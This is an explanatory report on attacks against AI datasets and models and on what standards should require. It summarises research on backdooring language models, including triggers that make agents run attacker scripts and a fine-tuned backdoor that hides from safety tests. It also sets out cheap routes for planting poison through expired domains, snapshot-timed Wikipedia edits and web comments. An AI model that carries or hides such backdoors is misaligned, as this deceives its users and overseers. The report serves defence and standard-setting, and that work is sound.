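# Data poisoning, reverse attacks and model theft: the threats to AI datasets and models, and what security standards should require

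## What do poisoning, reverse attacks and model theft threaten?

Data poisoning, reverse attacks and model theft are attacks on machine learning systems, in which a program learns from examples instead of following written rules. Poisoning corrupts the examples. A reverse attack uses the finished program to recover hidden information about those examples. Theft gives an outsider the program itself, or an imitation good enough to replace it. Attackers can often carry out these attacks without breaking into a computer, for instance by posting text that a developer will later gather from the web, or by sending many ordinary-looking requests to a public service. Patched servers and strong passwords are therefore not enough, and standards bodies have had to work out what else to require.

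### A spam filter and its parts

Suppose an email provider wants to filter out spam. Its staff collect a few hundred thousand old messages and label each one "spam" or "legitimate". These labelled messages are the training set, and training is the automatic procedure that turns them into a working filter. A very simple filter has one number for every word, perhaps 2.1 for "lottery" and −0.8 for "invoice". It adds up the numbers for the words in a message and marks the message as spam if the total is above some threshold. Before training, the numbers are arbitrary. The training program runs the filter on the labelled messages, measures how far the filter's results are from the labels, shifts every number a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process.

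Those numbers are the weights. The weights and the design (here, "add up and compare with a threshold") together make up the model. We can write it as a function y = f(x; w), where x is the message, y is the verdict and w stands for the weights. A large language model has the same two parts, with billions of weights and a far more complicated f. Anyone who has both parts can run the model on their own machines.

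Few developers train a model from scratch. The provider could take another company's general language model and train it further on its own mail, which is called fine-tuning. Running the finished model on a new message is called inference, though in "membership inference", an attack described below, the word has its everyday meaning of deduction. If the provider sells its filter to other firms, it will probably do so through an application programming interface (API). The customers' programs send messages in and get verdicts back, but the customers never see the model's weights.

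A spammer can poison the data by getting several hundred messages about invoices into the training set under the label "legitimate". This lowers the filter's weight for "invoice", so the next fraudulent invoice goes through. An outsider can carry out a reverse attack by studying the filter's scores and working out that a particular letter from a clinic was among the training messages. A rival can steal the model by copying the file of weights, or by submitting a million messages through the API and training a substitute on the verdicts.

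Spam filters are among the oldest targets of poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the poisoning of spam classifiers to 2008, two years after the first such attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms.

Data poisoning, reverse attacks and model theft each include several kinds of attack. Data poisoning means placing or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants, or performs worse than it should. It can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a filter with a backdoor might work normally but pass anything signed with a certain odd phrase. Model poisoning means tampering directly with a model or a pre-trained component, so that everyone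 who builds on it inherits the change.

Among reverse attacks, membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data, as with the clinic's letter. Model inversion uses the model's outputs to reconstruct features or typical examples of the data. Training-data extraction gets a generative model, one that produces text or images, to repeat passages of its training data word for word.

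Stealing a model by querying it is called model extraction. A related technique, distillation, trains one model on another model's outputs. Distillation is common and counts as theft only when done without permission, but people dispute where permission ends.

Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a sound model give a wrong answer, are a separate threat. A spammer who writes "l0ttery" to evade a filter, for example, neither changes nor steals the training set or the model's weights.

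### Which property each attack breaks

Security engineers try to protect three properties of a dataset or model. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can learn what it contains. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with, replaced or forged it. Availability means that legitimate users can get the service they need when they need it. The *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) from TC260, China's national committee for information security standards, also includes in availability the ability to recover quickly after an incident.

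Reverse attacks and model theft both breach confidentiality, the first of the training data and the second of the model, and they often harm different people. Stealing a spam filter costs its owner money, whereas leaking the messages it was trained on harms the customers who wrote them. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a catalogue from the Japanese government's AI safety institute (AISI Japan), gives the more serious example of a diagnostic system that leaks the medical data it was trained on.

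Poisoning is harder to classify, although it obviously damages integrity, since someone has altered the data. TC260 assigned it to the integrity of data and the availability of models. Vassilev and colleagues classify it by the attacker's aim: poisoning that makes a model produce the attacker's chosen answers violates integrity, while poisoning that stops other users from getting reliable service violates availability. AISI Japan lists poisoning under confidentiality, integrity and availability. It includes confidentiality because planted records can make a model leak information about other records in the dataset. Its availability entry covers the sabotage of "unlearning", the removal of particular training samples from a model. The two schemes also classify poisoned linear-regression models differently, with Vassilev and colleagues listing them under availability and AISI Japan under integrity.

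The Japanese listing has a practical advantage, because a standards committee that classifies poisoning only as an integrity threat will ask developers to check for tampering and may never ask whether tampered data has made the model more likely to leak information. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, collect the evidence that one kind of attack can make another easier. They sort attacks by direction: from data to model (poisoning), from model to data (reverse attacks) and from model to model (extraction). Poisoning can make membership inference much easier, and attackers can use an extracted copy of a model as a starting point for recovering the original model's training data. But in one experiment they cite, a backdoor made later extraction less effective.

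### The 2019 white paper

The grouping of these three threats and the idea of standards that address them stage by stage come from a white paper by the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee (TC260). The committee's working group on big-data security wrote the text, which is dated October 2019. TC260 released it on 27 December that year, according to SESEC (2020), a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. Twenty-nine companies and institutions compiled it, including Tsinghua University, Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba. The English translation uses "security" almost throughout for 安全, which also means "safety".

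The white paper surveys missing standards and sets no rules of its own. TC260 found that China's existing standards dealt mainly with applications such as biometric recognition and autonomous driving, and with supporting fields such as big data and personal information, while few addressed the security of AI itself. Section 4.1 describes these gaps. On data, the committee recommended that research take up "data poisoning, reverse attacks, and model theft faced by AI datasets", and that standards follow the data life cycle and cover dataset protection, algorithm model protection and "resilience against reverse attacks". It did not say how much resilience would be enough, but recommended developing indicators for testing, with dataset security and privacy protection among the priorities.

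The recommended protections have changed less than the threats listed with them. *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (姚, 上官 and colleagues, 2023), the white paper's second edition, again calls for dataset protection, model protection and resistance to reverse attacks, this time in guides for companies that provide AI services. It now lists the threats as adversarial examples, hill-climbing attacks (which improve an input step by step), model theft and supply-chain attacks, and poisoning no longer has its own entry in that list. China's 2024 plan for AI standards still has a part for data, algorithm and model security, according to SESEC's *Landscape of AI Security Standards in China* (2025).

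### What "reverse attack" means here

The term "reverse attack" was used loosely from the start. TC260 described model stealing as the use of "reverse attack technology" to obtain both a model's parameters and its training data. Other Chinese writers of the time also grouped the two together. CAICT's *人工智能数据安全白皮书* (2019), a white paper on AI data security from a telecommunications industry research institute, treats the recovery of training data as a consequence of model theft. It gives membership inference as its example, although membership inference doesn't require a stolen model. 姚 and colleagues still write of obtaining models and data "in reverse", by theft and by membership inference.

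This report treats reverse attacks and model theft separately because a standard has to assign duties, and the duties differ. Limiting how fast a customer may query an API slows down copying, but it does little for a patient whose record the model repeats on the first request. In the rest of this report, a reverse attack is any attack that infers or recovers information about the training data from a model's outputs, parameters or training updates. Model theft is the recovery of the parameters themselves. The two are related, since a thief with a copy of the weights is well placed to go after the data.

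Vassilev and colleagues class both reverse attacks and model theft as "privacy attacks". Their "data privacy attacks" correspond to reverse attacks, and their "model privacy attacks" to model extraction. They explain that researchers in this field came to use "privacy" as the top-level term where traditional cybersecurity would use "confidentiality". European drafters kept the older term. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act lists "confidentiality attacks" alongside data poisoning and model poisoning, and the draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI also uses the term. Read plainly, it covers leaks of both data and models.

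AISI Japan leaves out the theft of a model by someone who breaks in through a flaw in a network device, because it considers this conventional cybersecurity. This report counts it as model theft, because the owner loses the same thing however the weights are taken.

### The data life cycle in six stages

Poisoned data can enter a system months before anyone notices its effect, and a reverse attack can expose a record long after it was collected, so these threats need to be considered across the data's life cycle. In TC260's diagram, data passes from acquisition to use, which covers preparation, model training, testing, deployment, the processing of live data and the output of predictions. Storage, sharing and transfer accompany these steps. The diagram has no stage for deletion. The scheme below condenses the sequence and adds disposal at the end.

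| Stage | What happens | What TC260 noted in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The developer obtains raw data from users, sensors, the web or sellers | Excessive collection; use beyond what people authorised; sensitive biometrics; poor or poisoned data; difficulty of opting out once a model exists |
| Preparation and labelling | Staff or contractors clean, merge and label the data | Merging can re-identify anonymous people; labellers can steal, leak or contaminate data |
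| Training | The weights adjust to the data, and the developer tests the result | Poisoning takes effect here |
| Storage and sharing | Data and model files sit in databases, move between cloud and devices, and go to partners | Insecure storage; partners with weaker protection; ordinary transmission risks |
| Use in operation | The model receives live data and returns answers | Automated decisions that nobody can explain; model theft through queries |
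| Disposal | The developer deletes data, copies and retired models | No stage in the diagram |

The white paper's cases show that the committee focused on data-protection failures that could happen at any firm with a database. A Swedish school was fined 200,000 kronor for recording attendance by facial recognition, and the Chinese company SenseNets left a database without a password, exposing facial-recognition information on more than 2.5 million people. The stage-by-stage review of data risks briefly mentions poisoning, as a problem of data quality, and contamination by labellers, but omits reverse attacks. The table's entries that place poisoning in training and theft in operation come from a separate list of attacks. TC260 therefore asked for standards that would address the three threats across the life cycle without having worked out at which stages each occurs.

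Disposal matters, although the diagram omits it. If the email provider deletes a customer's old messages, the model still keeps the weights that those messages helped to set, and an attacker can still read whatever those weights reveal. TC260 made a related point when it said that people can hardly withdraw their data from a model already in use.

### What a standard is, and what "shall" means

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. A recognised body approves it, usually after its members reach consensus. Familiar examples cover plug sizes and paper formats. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. NIST's taxonomy has even less force. Vassilev and colleagues note that it is a voluntary reference and creates no legal requirement.

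In a standard, the verb shows whether a provision is mandatory. Under the drafting rules of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Chinese standards use 应 for a requirement and 宜 for a recommendation, a distinction that careless translation can erase. A company that claims to conform must meet every requirement that applies to it, but does not have to follow the recommendations.

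If a standard says "the developer shall record the source of every training message", an auditor who finds that the email provider has messages without a recorded source can refuse the certificate. If it says "should" instead, the auditor can only note the gap. Even the "shall" requirement would not keep out a poisoned message, because a spammer's message also has a source that can be recorded.

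## How little poisoned data does it take to change a model?

Training lowers a model's average error over all its training examples, so anyone who can add examples has some influence on the weights. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents planted a simple backdoor in models of every size they tried, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Earlier research on language models had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model means a vast amount of text. The backdoor in the 2025 study only made the models produce gibberish, and experiments with more harmful behaviour have given mixed results.

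### Why poisoning works

Researchers call the error on one example its loss. For n examples, training searches for the weights w that make the average loss as small as possible:

L(w) = (1/n) · (ℓ₁(w) + ℓ₂(w) + … + ℓₙ(w))

If an attacker has supplied a fraction ε of the examples, this average is a mixture of the loss on the clean examples, C(w), and the loss on the poisoned ones, P(w):

L(w) = (1 − ε) · C(w) + ε · P(w)

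The weights that best suit the clean data lie at the bottom of a valley in C, where a small step in any direction barely changes C. P generally slopes at that point, so training can lower the total by moving down P's slope until the rise in clean loss cancels the gain. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, calculate how far the weights move. For small ε the shift is approximately −ε·H⁻¹·g, where g is the slope of P and H describes how steeply C rises in each direction. Doubling the attacker's share therefore roughly doubles the shift. The shift is also larger in directions where the valley is nearly flat because the clean data hardly constrain the weights.

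The email provider's spam filter illustrates both effects. Suppose the weight for a word is the natural logarithm of the ratio of spam messages to legitimate messages containing it, with one added to each count to avoid dividing by zero. "Invoice" appears in 1,800 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, which gives a weight of −0.80. An attacker who adds 400 fraudulent invoices labelled "legitimate" lowers it to −0.89. If the provider had collected twice as much mail, the same 400 messages would lower it only to −0.85, because more clean messages containing the word would offset them.

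Now suppose the 400 messages also contain a made-up word that nobody else uses. Its weight drops to −6.0 whether the provider has a hundred thousand clean messages or a hundred million, because none of them contains the word. A backdoor trigger works in much the same way.

### The attacker's problem on two levels

An attacker with a precise goal can treat the choice of poison as an optimisation problem. Let D be the clean data, A the attacker's examples, and G(w) a score for how well a model with weights w serves the attacker. The attacker looks for

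the A that maximises G(w*), where w* is the w that minimises L(w; D ∪ A)

and has to keep A within some limit, such as a number of examples or a degree of alteration that people will not notice. The inner problem, finding w*, is the developer's ordinary training. For a spammer, G might be the proportion of fraudulent invoices that get through. For a saboteur it might be the model's average error on everything.

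An exact solution takes a lot of computation, because the attacker would have to train a new model to evaluate each candidate A. The attacker may also need to know the developer's model and data. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists some shortcuts. An attacker can optimise the poison against a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one, or choose examples that push the weights in the same direction as training directly on the attacker's goal would. In the language-model experiments described below, the researchers mostly skipped such optimisation and wrote or generated documents containing the behaviour or claims they wanted. The amounts of poison they report were therefore enough to work, but an attacker with a better method might need less.

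### Availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning

Availability poisoning makes a model perform worse overall. In the 2008 attack on spam filters, researchers created spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it began to reject legitimate messages. Mislabeling examples can have a similar effect, but according to NIST the attacker may have to mislabel a large percentage of the training set. The developer will usually notice either attack because accuracy falls.

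Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs, such as invoices from one sender, and leaves its other answers unchanged. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily with several mislabeled examples that resemble the target.

Backdoor poisoning changes how a model handles inputs that contain a trigger, which the attacker can add to any input. In BadNets, which NIST dates to 2017 and calls the first such attack, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels. The classifier learned to put any image with the patch into the attacker's chosen class.

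In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the examples but someone else labels them correctly. NIST's example is malware detection, where anyone can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus software assigns the labels. With images, an attacker might slightly alter a picture of a dog so that people still see a dog, but the network's internal representation of it moves close to that of a particular picture of a cat. After training on the altered picture with its correct label, "dog", the model may classify that cat as a dog. Both targeted and backdoor attacks have clean-label versions. The backdoor versions typically need more poisoned examples, but the attacker doesn't need to control the labels, and checking every label won't reveal the attack.

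Language models are easiest to poison during pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training, which mostly uses no separate labels. The model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. The next token serves as the label, so whoever writes a document supplies both the examples and the labels.

### The percentage assumption

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison from pretraining would still affect a finished chatbot. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (weights) on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of those tokens. Then they turned the models into chatbots through post-training, which meant fine-tuning them on example answers and on people's preferences between answers.

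Zhang and colleagues tried to plant four behaviours in a model. Three were backdoors: producing gibberish, repeating the private text in the model's prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, which needed no trigger, was a preference for one product over another or a belief in a false comparison, such as California being larger than Texas. All except compliance with harmful requests measurably survived post-training. The researchers also tried smaller shares of poisoned data for the gibberish backdoor, and 0.001% was still clearly enough.

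In a training set of a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion poisoned tokens. If attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, larger training sets would be harder to poison. Zhang and colleagues could not test whether attackers need a fixed percentage, because they trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given percentage always meant the same number of poisoned tokens.

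### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while varying the amount of clean data. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. For each combination of model size and data amount, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random among the clean ones and repeated every run with three random seeds, producing 72 models in all.

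Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. The trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, came next, followed by 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a tokeniser's vocabulary. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. A perplexity of 100 means roughly that a typical token had a 1% chance of coming next. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text.

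With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every size. "Near-constant" still allows some differences. In Anthropic's chart for 250 documents, the 600-million-parameter model ended about 240 points up, and the three larger models ended up by 400 or more. With 500 documents, the four curves largely overlapped.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents therefore made up 0.00016% of its training data, or about one token in 620,000. The last column below shows how many documents of the same length would make up the older budget of 0.1%.

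| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The older and newer results agree fairly well when the poisoned data is measured in tokens. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor clearly worked with 1 million or more poisoned tokens (0.001% of 100 billion), but not with 100,000. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the threshold was between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different kinds of documents and only Zhang and colleagues tested the models after post-training.

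### Where the count matters and where the share does

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a different backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters on data that contained between 0.1% and 5% poison. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Each example was less effective when many appeared in the same training step, so the researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive steps that include poison. They also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poison by clean data.

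The pattern held in fine-tuning too. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The number needed did depend on other settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. In the dataset of 1,000, it rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers reduced the learning rate.

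A later experiment allows a rough check on a behaviour without a trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted preferences such as Citroën over Renault in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and measured how often a model rated the attacker's favourite as the more probable answer. They set the poison as a share of the training set, but the amounts can be calculated because they trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter. The 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% poison and the 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% were both trained on somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens. The rate at which they favoured the attacker's choice rose by 9.5 percentage points in the smaller model and 11.1 in the larger, despite the tenfold difference in share. Other pairs match less well. About 600,000 poisoned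 tokens raised the rate by 16 points in a 150-million-parameter model, while about 520,000 raised it by 11.2 points in the largest model.

The share of poisoned data is the better guide to its effect on a model's general quality. Halder and colleagues corrupted a fraction ε of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity approximately followed a power law, C·εᵃ, where C and a varied with model size and the length of training. This fits the spam-filter example, because clean text counteracts general damage, as clean messages about invoices do, but does little to weaken an association with a trigger that it never contains.

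A limit on the percentage of suspect data is therefore weak protection against backdoors. If a standard allowed 0.001%, the developer of the 13-billion-parameter model could accept 2.6 million poisoned tokens, six times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed, and still comply. Needing only 250 poisoned documents may help attackers less in practice than it appears to. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty was always getting any text into a training set, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make that page longer.

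### False medical claims and dangerous commands

In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* article, Alber, Yang and colleagues studied medical misinformation, a more plausible aim for an attacker than making a chatbot produce gibberish. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a simulated attack in which the researchers planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. They used an AI system to write the misinformation and planted it in the Pile, a large collection of text. One example was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. According to NYU Langone, where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

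That share, one part in 100,000, is about six times the share that 250 documents made up of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model. The attack is still worrying because false claims of this kind need no trigger, so a patient or doctor could run into them by asking an ordinary question. The usual open-source medical benchmarks also did not detect the poisoned models.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor in agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker whenever it encountered the trigger. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then post-trained the models on clean data. They gave each model 32 attempts at every test request and counted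 a success if at least one attempt contained the malicious command. When the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur in a user's own request, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in other text, the largest model's success rate was only 10.5%.

The amount of poison was far greater than in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues count 2,500 documents as 0.0005% of their data, so 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with only 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 1.4% of requests, and never on the same tasks without the trigger. Those 2,500 documents were ten times the number that reliably caused gibberish, but they had only a small effect here. Part of the difference may come from the post-training,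 which Souly and colleagues' gibberish models did not go through.

A standard should therefore not use 250 documents as a general threshold for danger. The figure comes from one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing insecure code. Hu and colleagues found that attacks were more successful on larger models, which gives no reason to expect large models to be safer. But they trained all three model sizes on the same amount of data, so their results cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the training data.

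### Whether later training removes the poison

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining, so an attacker usually needs the poison to survive further training on clean data. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiments, continued pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. Fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, worked much better. It reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and 100 such examples reduced it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. This test favoured the defender because the examples directly countered the behaviour the attacker had planted.

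Graf and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data weakened the planted preference, especially in larger models. With 0.1% poison, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the preference after fine-tuning, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size, and their backdoor remained almost intact after three rounds of clean post-training. In the largest model, the file-path trigger had a success rate of 92.0% after the first round and 92.7% after the last.

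The difference may lie in what the clean data covered. A preference between two brands affects answers to ordinary questions, so ordinary chat data can pull the model back towards normal answers. Clean data that never contains a backdoor's trigger doesn't train the model to respond to that trigger differently. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation only in part. Their planted preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while their backdoor for harmful requests, which did have a trigger, did not, although the trigger often made the finished models incoherent. Until someone can predict which kinds of poison survive fine-tuning on clean data, developers who use it still need other evidence that their models have no backdoor.

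## How does poisoned data get into a training set?

In most of the experiments above, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An outside attacker has to get it in some other way, which can be cheap when the data comes from the web. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. They found no sign that anyone had done so. More recent campaigns have put text into public web archives, but there is much less evidence that they changed a trained model.

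### Web addresses that change hands

Many large image datasets are published as a list of web addresses, each with a caption, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the images themselves. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from those addresses, where the pictures may have changed since the maintainer collected them. In split-view poisoning, an attacker exploits this by buying a listed domain name after its registration lapses and serving different pictures to everyone who later downloads the dataset. The captions stay the same because they are part of the published list.

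Carlini and colleagues checked which domains had expired and which of those were for sale. The table shows their results for five of the datasets. The image counts are calculated from the shares, and the purchasable shares are minimums.

| Dataset | Images listed | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 would buy | Images that $1,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | about 230,000 |
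| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | about 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | about 14,000 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | about 600 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but a new one can be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its data.

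An attacker would need far fewer images than that. In their own copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, whose captions already suited their purpose and which were hosted on domains that were for sale. An image model trained on the altered copy put a chosen picture into the wrong category in 60% of attempts. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

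People were still downloading these datasets years after their release. The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. In six months, they counted over 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs of an earlier attack and found only a domain speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement.

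After the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets began to include a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged, an option to check these hashes. But three large datasets published in 2023, after the warning, did not include them.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

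An attacker who can change a page only briefly can still poison a dataset by making the change just before the page is copied, which is called frontrunning. Wikipedia, for example, does not allow developers to crawl its live site and offers them regular snapshots instead. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently.

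When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, the English snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs worked through the articles in numerical order at a steady pace, so an attacker could estimate when one of them would reach a given article:

expected time = start of this snapshot + (time the last snapshot reached the article − start of the last snapshot)

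If the last snapshot reached an article nine hours after it began, the next one will probably do the same. Predictions made this way were usually right to within about 30 minutes. To allow for further uncertainty about the earlier times, the researchers assumed that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the snapshot. About 32% of the reversions in their data took more than an hour.

The researchers estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would have got into a snapshot. Of 35 editions in other languages, 22 were easier to poison, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. The researchers calculated these figures from records of past edits, without making any themselves, and did not account for the blocks and rate limits that would stop someone from editing thousands of articles at once. They suggested taking articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while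 trusted editors corrected it. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to its procedure.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is a small part of a modern training set. Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds roughly two billion web pages a month. Graf and colleagues studied whether an attacker could get text into it by posting comments on other people's websites. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of 181,857 archived pages. When they replaced existing comments with their own text, 71.9% of it survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed the quality filters of a recent training set. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages.

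A program could post that many comments, but the estimate probably overstates what an attacker could achieve. It assumes that every page with comments is open to posting, and it ignores moderators and spam filters. The inserted comments averaged under 40 words, so 250 of them would contain fewer than 10,000 words, whereas the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment contained 420,000 tokens. Online advertisements also put text on other people's pages, but they turned out to be useless for poisoning because their content does not appear in the plain text that crawlers save.

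### Labellers and insiders

The people who prepare collected data can poison it more easily than any outsider. They don't have to guess which pages a crawler will visit, and they can often set the labels. A contractor who spends ten seconds on each message could mislabel the 400 fraudulent invoices in the spam-filter example in little more than an hour. Contractors also write example answers for chatbots, and Souly and colleagues needed at most 90 poisoned examples to plant a language-switching backdoor during fine-tuning.

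The provider could give each message to three labellers and use the majority label. This would stop one dishonest contractor, but not an employee who edits the file after the vote. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends protecting data against insiders from the moment an organisation receives it. It also recommends that whoever revises a dataset digitally sign the new version. A signature identifies who made a change, which may deter an insider, but it cannot show whether the change was honest.

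### Fine-tuning data, user feedback and borrowed models

Fine-tuning sets are far smaller than pretraining sets, and developers often take them from public repositories. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, shows how someone might build a malicious fine-tuning set. The researchers mixed three kinds of examples: requests containing a trigger, paired with the attacker's preferred response; the same kind of requests without the trigger, paired with a normal response; and a large number of ordinary instructions. They trained most of their poisoned models on a mixture with 10% poison. In the version meant to defeat safety training, the examples without a trigger taught the model to keep refusing harmful requests, so a developer who tested it with harmful requests that lacked the trigger would see nothing wrong.

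Attackers can also poison a training set through user feedback if the developer trains on it. Suppose the email provider retrains its filter whenever customers press "not spam". A spammer with a few hundred accounts can send messages to all of them and press the button each time. Researchers have also used poisoned preference data to plant a trigger that makes a chatbot give harmful answers. The NSA guidance therefore recommends retesting a model whenever new data or user feedback goes into it, and protecting that data as carefully as the original training set.

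Developers who never train on poisoned data can still end up with a poisoned model if they download a tampered one from a public repository and build on it. Fine-tuning on clean data may not remove the poison, since it left Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor almost intact. The NSA advises customers to ask for a formal certificate that a model's training data contained no known compromised data. The certificate would not cover poison the supplier has not discovered, or changes someone made directly to the weights.

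### Documents retrieved while answering

Many chatbots search the web or a company's files before answering and add the passages they find to the model's input. A false document can then change the answer without changing the model's weights, so this isn't strictly data poisoning, and the operator can end the effect by blocking the document. But it works much faster than poisoning training data. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by skill at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. Live search is a much likelier explanation than the training named in Schneier's title, because developers don't retrain and release their models overnight.

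Checking documents by eye isn't always enough. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) describes PDF files that show one text to a human reader while software extracts a different one. Many of the PDF programs and AI services in the study were vulnerable. An employee could read such a file, approve it for the company's library and never see the text that the chatbot will use.

### The Pravda network

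The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an estimate quoted in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Several groups that track the network believe its real audience is AI systems. Leaked documents show that the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions, has had similar plans. One of its projects called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, to influence both search engines and chatbots, according to InternetUA's summary of a Bloomberg investigation (2026).

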